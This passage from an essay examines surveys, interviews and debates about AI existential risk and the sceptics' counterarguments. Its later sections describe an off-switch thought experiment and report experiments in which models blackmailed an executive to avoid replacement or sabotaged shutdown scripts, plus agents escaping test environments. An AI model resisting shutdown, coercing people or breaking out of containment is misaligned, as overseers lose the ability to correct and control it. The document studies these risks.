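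Researchers who seriously believed in a 5 per cent chance of human extinction might be expected to rank it as their top concern, because the loss would be so vast. Few did, which suggests that many hold the 5 per cent estimate loosely, or that worry depends more on how near and likely a harm is than on its size. The London result is therefore a better guide to what researchers worried about, at least in 2024, than to what they thought possible.

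The surveys also sampled different populations. The London sample included scientists who only apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Only 5 per cent of those who agreed worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed.

### How much the missing replies could matter

O'Donovan and colleagues reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent for the London survey. AI Impacts put that rate at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own 2023 survey. Both London figures are correct because they are based on counts of different people.

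| London survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The fairest comparison of response rates uses the same stage for both surveys. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 answered at least one question and 14 per cent reached the last one, while 7.6 per cent started the London survey and 5.3 per cent completed it. The AI Impacts rate was roughly double at the first stage and more than double at the second. Unlike the London team, AI Impacts paid its respondents.

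But a low response rate is harmful only if the people who reply differ from those who do not. The size of the error depends on how much likelier one side is to answer. If *k* is how many times as likely people with a certain view are to reply, then

odds among respondents = *k* × odds in the whole population

where the odds are the share who hold the view divided by the share who do not. For the 36 per cent of NLP researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible, the odds are 36 ÷ 64, or about 0.56. If they were twice as likely as the others to reply, the true odds are 0.28 and the true share is 22 per cent. The table does the same for three findings.

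| Finding | Reported | If people with this view were twice as likely to reply | If they were half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is the greatest worry (London, 2024) | 3.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible (NLP, 2022) | 36% | 22% | 53% |
| Safety research deserves a higher priority (AI Impacts, 2023) | 70% | 54% | 82% |

A twofold difference would be a severe bias, but the broad conclusions would mostly hold even then. Few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, and most wanted more safety research. The NLP figure is the least certain, since the true share could be a modest minority or a slight majority.

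Response rates differed less than twofold between the groups that AI Impacts could compare. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84 per cent of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the overall figure. Differences of opinion between people who replied and people who did not are harder to measure, because nobody knows what the majority who did not reply think.

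### Favourable answers and unfriendly colleagues

People who wanted the campaign to succeed raised a different objection. "Pragmatic AI Safety", a 2022 series of online posts by Dan Hendrycks and a co-author, warned that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words among machine learning researchers. They thought "safety" was becoming more acceptable because people associated it with respectable subjects such as robustness and reliability, while talk of superintelligence still met with derision.

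A reader asked how this fitted with the 2016 survey, in which most respondents had agreed that Russell's argument identified an important problem. The co-author replied that the claim rested mainly on Hendrycks's years in the field, and that surveys do not always convey how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. Respondents could also consider the problem important without thinking that anyone should work on it now. Most respondents to the survey had rated work on it as less valuable than other work in AI.

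The point about the two questions is sound, and the 2016 figures support it. The rest is one researcher's experience, and Hendrycks may have attracted more mockery than most by working on the subject openly. When AI Impacts repeated its survey a few weeks after the posts appeared, only a minority still thought the work less valuable. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that safety was simply toxic in the field, but researchers could well have answered favourably in private and still rolled their eyes at a colleague's talk on superintelligence. A doctoral student choosing a subject would have cared more about that reaction than about the survey answers.

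### From answers to action

Surveys are most convincing as evidence against sweeping claims, such as that no AI researcher takes extinction seriously or that most are deeply worried about it. They also indicate priorities fairly well when respondents have to compare one thing with another, as in the London question and AI Impacts' question about the value of safety work. But they are poor at measuring exactly how strongly someone holds a belief, and a probability alone leaves out the reasons for it, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to find.

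The surveys are even weaker evidence of what researchers will do. In the NLP survey, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that their field should make more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences such as linguistics and psychology. Michael and colleagues wondered why so little of this work was being done. They suggested that the answers might be wishful thinking, and that perhaps few people knew how to get useful results from it. AI safety had the same difficulty, since most of the researchers who assessed Russell's problem in 2022 thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

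## Interviews and tests of persuasive material

Survey teams mostly had to guess why respondents answered as they did. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a Stanford postdoc who had come from Russell's Berkeley centre, spoke to 97 researchers one at a time, presented the case that advanced AI could be dangerous, and asked what they thought of it.

### Who agreed to talk

Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. According to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), the other five were generally more senior, and Gates picked them as particularly useful people to ask about safety. The emailed invitation offered payment and described a study of how active researchers see AI and the future of their field. Like the AI Impacts invitations, it did not mention AI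 safety.

Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors replied, compared with 15 per cent or more in the AI Impacts surveys. Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money. That is a bigger problem for these interviews than for a survey, because friendly people may be more inclined to say what the interviewer hopes to hear. The interviewees included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States.

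The conversations took place by video and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk at Stanford, Gates noted that Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have made catastrophe seem more plausible, and that the interviews ended just before a run of impressive AI papers in April and May.

### Two arguments and the replies to them

Most of the researchers (76 per cent) had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Few had thought about what AI might be like in 50 years.

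Gates asked whether there would ever be AI general enough to replace a scientist or a chief executive. At some point in the conversation, 75 per cent of interviewees said they expected it. Of these, 32 per cent thought it would take less than 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, 18 per cent said longer, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Another 22 per cent of interviewees said it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

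Gates then used the example of an AI chief executive to present two arguments that Russell had also made. Its owners tell it to maximise profit, treat people fairly, keep some money in reserve and avoid side effects. The argument about the alignment problem was that a highly intelligent system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

The other argument was about instrumental incentives. In it, an AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it looks for ways to prevent shutdown. If it needs people's approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out the awkward facts.

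| Argument | Gave a view | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The columns overlap because people changed their answers as they talked. Of 95 researchers, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Gates's team counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58 per cent. Counting only those who never called it invalid would have given at most 39 per cent. For the instrumental incentives argument, the same change lowers the figure from 60 per cent to at most 44 per cent. The interviews therefore show only that opinion was split.

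The labels are also rough. One person, who knew what the project was about, did most of the labelling, and nobody checked all of it. In the June talk, before the full count, Gates had the impression that researchers agreed much less with the argument about instrumental incentives, but the count shows almost no difference.

Some of those who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of making AI work. Others said companies would test systems before release and catch the faults, or that nobody would design the objective so badly. Some thought perfect alignment was unnecessary. Others said humans are misaligned with each other and society copes.

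Gates usually argued back. Gates answered the comparison with humans by saying that most people have little power and share a biology and often a culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger. Gates found it harder to see why ordinary progress would solve the problem, given who was building the systems and what they wanted from them.

The point about testing is stronger than the point about design, since engineers do catch many faults by testing. It fails only against a system that behaves well because it is being tested. In early 2022 that case was hypothetical, and few of these researchers had any reason to have considered it.

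The most common replies to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would choose an objective that did not create them, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the machine. Some researchers said that someone could shut the machine down, or that nobody had to tell it that this was possible. Gates answered that a machine able to run a company would probably realize it could be shut down, and might copy itself elsewhere before that happened. But Gates was sympathetic to researchers who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer, and agreed that it makes sense to wait if AGI is 300 years and several new paradigms away.

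Seventeen people were more worried about deliberate misuse of AI, and 11 thought other large dangers, such as nuclear war, were worse. These researchers could accept both arguments and still not want to work on the problems involved.

### Why few wanted to join

Gates asked some of the researchers, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 whose answers were recorded, 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested and three already did such work. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the 55 were a favourable group. The 13 who were potentially interested made up 13 per cent of all 97 researchers.

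Almost all of the 13 said they would first have to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no often felt the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other interests and skills. Some wanted to see an example of the danger in a current system. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to be useful.

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, suspected that many interviewees had misunderstood the question about their interest as asking whether they were free to fit an alignment project into their existing research. That would explain why their interest had so little to do with whether they accepted the alignment argument. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32 per cent of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31 per cent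 of those who did not accept it. The agendas written for machine learning researchers had tried to supply specific problems that could fit into their research, but most of the people Gates interviewed had not heard the word "alignment".

Gates also found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have more highly cited papers. This is some evidence against the view that only marginal figures took the danger seriously, but the correlation with university rank was modest (0.37), and it came from a search through dozens of possible correlations, some of which would look strong by chance. The results by research area are even less reliable because they depended on how researchers were classified. Among those who described their own area as deep learning, 45 per cent accepted the alignment argument, but the figure was 65 per cent when the team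 classified people by their websites and Google Scholar pages.

### Five months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again, leaving out 11 who had agreed in advance to the release of their transcripts. Gates asked for permission to publish the transcripts and added two yes-or-no questions about whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the researchers' beliefs and whether it had led to any new action in their work. Eighty-two (95 per cent) replied.

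| View of the alignment argument in the interview | Replies | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Did not call it valid | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| All | 82 | 42 (51%) | 12 (15%) |

If these answers are accurate, the interviews influenced people in relatively little time. The 82 interviews, at 50 minutes each, took about 68 hours, or less than six hours of conversation for each person who did something new.

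A "lasting effect" need not be a move towards the interviewer's view. People who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often than people who had. They may have been persuaded later, simply found the conversation interesting, or become surer that the argument was wrong. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved or how far. The question about action was equally broad, since reading one paper and starting a new research programme would both count as a yes.

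None of the 13 people who had voiced interest in alignment reported a new action. Everyone who did report one had either said no to alignment work or had no answer on record. This could easily be chance, since only 11 of the 13 replied, and at the overall rate of 15 per cent there is about a one-in-six chance that none of 11 people would have acted. Still, it suggests that saying "I might be interested" to a friendly interviewer predicts very little about later action.

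The study also had no control group. Between March and July these researchers saw new language models and image generators, and some of them might have started to think about safety anyway. Gates could have interviewed a random half of the volunteers in February and the other half in August, and asked everyone in July about their beliefs and recent work. If 15 per cent of those not yet interviewed had also begun something related to safety, the same result among those interviewed could not be credited to the interviews.

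Gates made the case, paid the participants and later asked them whether it had persuaded them, so someone who had enjoyed the conversation might have said yes out of politeness. In notes on the interviews, Gates compared them to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates came across as friendly, knew the technical background and had a Stanford post, and a less personable advocate might get different results.

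### What 28 authors thought of eight introductions

Later that year Gates and Collin Burns tested written and recorded material. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports that about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021 went through eight introductions to AI safety. Six were by people already mentioned: Steinhardt, Gates, Bowman, Schulman, Russell and Christiano. The other two were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy.

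The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a ranking, in which some items nearly tied.

| Rank | Material | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (first posts) | 2 |
| 2–3 | Gates, talk on the interviews | 6 |
| 2–3 | Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety | 1 |
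| 4–5 | Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 |
| 4–5 | Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Christiano, talk on alignment research | 5 |
| 7 | Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 3 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material aimed at a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. In their comments, participants asked for material from AI researchers and evidence from experiments. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. The work of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which committed safety advocates tended to admire, ranked last.

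The extremes of the ranking fit that conclusion better than the middle does. Gates was not an AI researcher but did very well, while Russell and Christiano were and did not. Small differences in score also mean little. On liking, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, about the same size as the difference itself. (Because the same people rated both, a test that compared each person's two scores might have been more sensitive.)

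Everyone received the material in the same order and knew who had written it. Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's posts and may have seemed worse by comparison. A famous name could also have made an argument seem deeper. Participants could tell that the organisers favoured safety work, and Gates had not yet paid them when they rated Gates's talk, though they still seemed happy to criticise it.

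Readers of the results raised a more basic objection, that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. In them, Steinhardt argues that AI systems gain new kinds of ability as they grow, so the future may not resemble the present. An article on another subject could have topped the ranking, since none of the three questions was about whether anyone had changed their mind.

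If readers agreed with one essay at 6 out of 7 both before and after reading it, while another essay moved them from 2 to 4, the ranking would favour the first even though only the second changed their views. This objection is sound, and Gates accepted that the items differed in content as well as presentation. The pilot is useful evidence of what researchers will read without irritation, but it provides almost no evidence about persuasion.

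Some readers defended gentle introductions because they thought someone who starts to think about how AI might change could reach the more alarming arguments on their own. Others expected such a person to carry on as before. Nobody had data on this. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample to the idea that researchers will accept only mild material, because it discussed existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. It also covered what other researchers thought, including their objections, which may have made it seem less preachy.

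### Lessons from informal conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, discussed AI safety with colleagues for several years. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he put the number of conversations at between 100 and 200, mostly with doctoral students. Some were long, and others were brief chats at a poster he and a colleague had made in about an hour.

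Hobbhahn found people more open than he had expected, as long as he did not begin with extinction, which made them suspect that he wanted attention. They were more interested when he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see how a network reaches its outputs, and asked what might go wrong with a much more capable system. They took papers seriously but not blog posts. Many had confused AI safety with fairness or self-driving cars, and most thought deliberate abuse of AI was a bigger danger than accidents.

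Hobbhahn found that professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss the problem. This seems to conflict with Gates's finding about highly cited researchers, but neither result shows much about senior academics. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and Gates to about 15, ten of them assistant professors.

Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. Many preferred to describe their existing topic as safety research, and doctoral students knew that a real switch could mean fewer publications. Hobbhahn therefore stopped trying to convert anyone. Instead, he explained why some people worked on the problem and suggested projects near the listener's own field. He thought this was worth doing because these academics would one day review papers and allocate grants, even if they never worked on safety themselves. He also knew of people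 who had entered the field after talking to him.

Krueger (2019), in *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, estimated having spent 100 to 400 hours on such discussions as a student, and took a more direct approach. Krueger wanted researchers to address three claims:

1. Advanced AI increases the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, such as 1 per cent.
2. Reducing that risk requires knowing how to build safe systems, knowing that they are safe, and preventing people from building unsafe ones.
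3. This work is an ethical priority, because it matters greatly, few people do it, and it is hard but possible.

Krueger supported the opening claim with instrumental incentives, the trade-off between safety and performance, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. When Krueger presented the argument at an informal conference session, about 30 people expressed interest and three came. The claim about extinction got the least support. The listeners understood the reasons for concern but wanted a plausible, concrete story of how a disaster would happen. The phrase "ethical priority" also alarmed them until Krueger compared it to calling climate change an ethical priority.

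Three listeners are too few for a test, but Krueger's diagnosis drew on longer experience. It was that researchers often thought the case depended on AGI arriving soon, or had never encountered the argument about instrumental incentives. Many put the chance of an AI takeover barely above zero, and saw the case as a trick that used an enormous imagined loss to demand action on a negligible probability. Krueger later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" for most of those years, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

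Gates, Hobbhahn and Krueger agreed on many points, especially the need for concrete examples. But their findings do not independently confirm one another, because Gates and Burns cited Hobbhahn and had expected technical readings to do well, and all of them were advocates judging the results of their own advocacy. Their agreement is most convincing where it was unwelcome to them, as with the finding that researchers who believed the arguments seldom changed what they worked on.

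Their advice also raises a question of candour. Hobbhahn found it easier not to mention extinction unless someone asked, and Krueger had good results from saying almost nothing about how likely it was. Choosing an accessible starting point is ordinary teaching, but it becomes a problem if a student takes up interpretability without learning why the person who suggested it cares about it.

### Prizes for short arguments

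The worry about honesty grew in spring 2022, when the organisation later known as the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. Entries could be paragraphs or lines of up to 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. The organisers planned to test the best entries on each audience. They would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness, and they ruled out misleading ones.

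However, hundreds of slogans are hard to check for accuracy. One entrant wrote that most AI experts thought advanced AI was much more likely than climate change to wipe out humanity. When another participant doubted this, the entrant traced the claim to a journalist's article but could not find the journalist's source for "most". Someone else later submitted the same line in quotation marks.

One entry was also misleading, though nothing in it was false. It quoted a passage saying that 70 per cent of researchers in the 2016 survey agreed with Russell's broad argument. That figure includes the 31 per cent who called the problem only moderately important, and the passage left out that 63 per cent thought work on it was less valuable than other work in AI.

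Critics of such projects feared that choosing arguments for their persuasiveness would reward rhetoric, which can support false conclusions as well as true ones. When participants discussed paying for the opposing case too, one said the two efforts might cancel out. Another replied that the goal was to spread the truth, not to find it. This second participant was assuming the point in dispute, and the reply would have done little to reassure a researcher who was still undecided.

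The Center for AI Safety announced the results in August in *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022). It asked anyone who wanted to use the arguments in public to contact it first, and warned that outreach could do harm if people did not know their audience. This was sensible advice for reaching machine learning researchers, because they disliked alarm and speculation, and a 25-word warning can contain little else.

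### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the direction and size of the change, which Gates's follow-up could not do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk and then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares had people answer the same set of questions anonymously before and after the event.

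In one question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

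The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the shift, because the middle respondent only had to move from one range to the next. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129) instead of 6.4.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
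|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The design still has no control group, and the second survey came straight after the event, when social pressure was strongest and attendees had not had time to forget what they heard. Soares was both the speaker and one of the investigators. The study shows that an hour of argument can move an audience's stated estimates a little that same night.

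This audience was very different from the people Gates had cold-emailed. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Half worked outside academia and 15 per cent were retired. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject.

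Kestin and Soares suggested that the self-described experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's counterarguments, though only two of the ten changed their views at all. Gates had noticed a similar, faint pattern in 2022, with the interviews perhaps more likely to have a lasting effect on researchers who were new to the subject. If that is right, the campaign most easily persuaded machine learning researchers who had never heard the arguments, and each later round of persuasion would have been harder.

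## The sceptics' arguments and how they have fared

Most of the objections Gates's interviewees raised had been in print for years, often written by people who had built some of the most successful AI systems of the time. These critics argued that dangerous AI was too far off to matter, that machines would have no wish to dominate anyone, that safety work was premature, and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

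### Too far away to matter

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning could pick out pictures of cats, but did not help a machine know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and gave it no goals. The Roomba was perhaps the world's most independent robot, yet it could not tell a person from any other obstacle. Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. He pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, which took new mathematics as well as more computing power.

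To support his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, Andrew Ng cited machine translation. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that translation systems had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that almost all of deep learning's economic value came from supervised learning, which is limited by the supply of human-labelled examples.

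Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a more general argument in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. Mitchell wrote that researchers keep mistaking success on a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, and that what people find easy is often hardest for machines.

Brooks also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and many of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review, replied, much as Shanahan later did to Ng, that not knowing the date is no reason to think it distant. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who had watched every attempt at powered flight fail. Such a person could reasonably doubt that aeroplanes would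 come soon, but had no grounds for saying they were centuries away. MIRI acknowledged that this was no reason to expect AGI early either.

The field's own forecasts are a better test. In 2016, AI Impacts asked conference authors when AI would be able to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median estimate for a 50% chance was 50 years, or about 2066.

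In September 2026 an OpenAI model, building on an approach by human mathematicians, solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. According to *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. In November Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP≠VNP, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

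The 2016 definition also required the machine to generate its theorems, and most of these problems came from people, though some were open-ended. Anyone can ask how fast a computer could multiply two matrices, but the model's answer, a running time of *n* to the power 9/4, was itself a new theorem. Even if this part of the definition is counted as unmet, the forecast for the harder part was far too late.

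The same respondents predicted some other advances too early. They gave even odds that machines would be able to replace lorry drivers within ten years, and people still drive nearly all lorries. This miss is less clear-cut because the question was about feasibility, not adoption by companies. Machines proving theorems before replacing lorry drivers is roughly what we would expect from Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks.

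Brooks's predictions about robots have held up well too. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reported in mid-2026 that no robot could reliably help an old person with even one task such as washing or getting out of bed. He also reported that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any cluttered American home, and that driverless taxis still relied on remote staff.

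The mathematical results refute the claim that AI able to match leading experts at demanding intellectual work was centuries away. They also cast doubt on the obstacle Ng identified, since language models get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, though Ng had mentioned unlabelled data as a promising direction in the same answer. Brooks denied that the world was on the verge of "replacing scientists with AI programs" in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted in January 2025. Less than two years later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

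But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can immediately check whether a system's argument works. Nothing comparable exists for running a hospital or a company. Being able to prove theorems also doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous. The results remove a reason for complacency, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

The proofs in OpenAI's release make one of the campaigners' worries more concrete. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI. People could still trust that proof because a computer had checked it, but most of the work companies want from AI comes with no such check.

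Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier he and his most sceptical colleagues would have promised to panic once AI agents broke out of containment or solved problems like Navier–Stokes. He thought both had now happened, and he had no patience with people who then picked a new test. His criticism is fair to anyone who had accepted the old test, but it does not apply to Brooks, who told Ford that nothing yet built was anywhere near as good as an insect, and who has predicted since 2018 that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

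### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. Humans associate it with dominance because they descend from social, often violent primates, among whom clever individuals rose in rank. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems had not been through natural selection, so they had not needed to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence would serve whatever goals people gave them.

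This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and resents its makers, but Russell had never claimed that machines would have instincts. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed.

Russell described a simple imaginary world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's best plan includes pressing it, however small the chance that the human would have interfered. The robot needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct to do this. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

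LeCun accepted the mathematics but thought it relevant only to a world whose engineers could build a superintelligent machine yet were foolish enough to give it such an objective. He compared the argument to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and said designers would add a term to the objective that forbade harming anyone. Zador objected that attacking people would rarely be the best plan, because they retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

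The force field shows where the two sides really disagreed. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off, and the designers have set a penalty of half a point for harming her.

| Robot's plan | Chance of delivering the coffee | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Switch off the human | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
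| Block access to its own switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty stops the robot from attacking anyone, but the robot now blocks its off switch, because nobody thought to forbid that. Russell replied to Zador that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. The designers could add a second penalty, but they may not think of everything that matters before the robot does something else they failed to forbid.

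LeCun did not think designers had to get a machine's objective right the first time. He expected mistakes and wanted objectives that people could change whenever bad effects appeared. His example was Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks when that turned out to be harmful. Russell took the same example as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook's software had no way of resisting the correction, and a machine with the instrumental incentives Russell described might resist.

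LeCun's other replies were weaker. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but this does not apply to goals that never end, such as making money on the stock market. He also proposed specialised machines to police the others and claimed that they would always win, but these machines would need correct objectives too. Yoshua Bengio, then fairly relaxed about the danger himself, answered that in existing systems where one network judges another, the judge tends to be biased.

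Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. The figure was only an illustration, but it shows how much can depend on attitudes to risk. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would mean about 8 million expected deaths.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. In 2019 nobody could test this on a system that understood what being switched off meant, but by 2025 researchers could. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him unless he dropped the plan. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant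 to shut it down. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online summary from the EA Crux Project, reports a shutdown resistance rate of over 90 per cent for another model, Grok 4.

Nobody had designed these models to protect themselves, so the claim that machines will do so only if someone builds in the urge is no longer tenable. But the experiments are weaker evidence for Russell's explanation, which is that a machine will work out that it needs to survive to finish its task. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people trying to stay alive and many stories about computers resisting shutdown, and the models may be imitating these. That possibility is also a problem for Zador and LeCun, because it would mean that a machine can pick up the habits of an evolved species from that species' writing.

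The tests were artificial, and the results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown experiment on one of their own models, the resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. This supports LeCun's view that simple safeguards can work. But the researchers had to see the failure before they knew which instruction to add, and LeCun's approach depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. People noticed and survived these failures, as LeCun would have predicted, but had not prevented them.

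### Too early to be useful

Someone can accept that advanced AI will be dangerous and still think nobody can make it safe yet. Ng said he did not know how to work productively on something so far off. LeCun told Russell and Bengio that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until there was a visible path to a design for autonomous machines. He pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. Engineers made both safer by studying how actual machines failed.

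Russell answered that the problem lay in the general approach of optimising a fixed objective, so people could see that more capability would make it worse without knowing how future machines would work. MIRI argued that safety usually lags behind capability, because researchers find creating a new ability more interesting than securing it, and companies find it more profitable. MIRI also pointed to cryptographers, who had begun designing codes to resist quantum computers long before anyone had built one that could break existing codes.

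The cryptographers had an advantage because they knew in some detail what a quantum computer would be able to do, whereas AI safety researchers in 2014 did not know that the most capable systems of the next decade would be language models. Work that stayed close to existing learning systems has carried over best to later ones. Training on human ratings, for example, became a standard part of making chatbots. The off-switch game and MIRI's older research on idealised agents have had much less visible influence on the systems companies sell. To that extent, LeCun was right that researchers need something to work on.

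But the argument leaves out that waiting would have meant fewer researchers in the field. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, only about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and many of them had started when the sceptics thought it too early. Even if most of the early papers proved useless, these researchers could start on language models at once. The case for waiting also depended on having plenty of time.

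### A distraction from present harms

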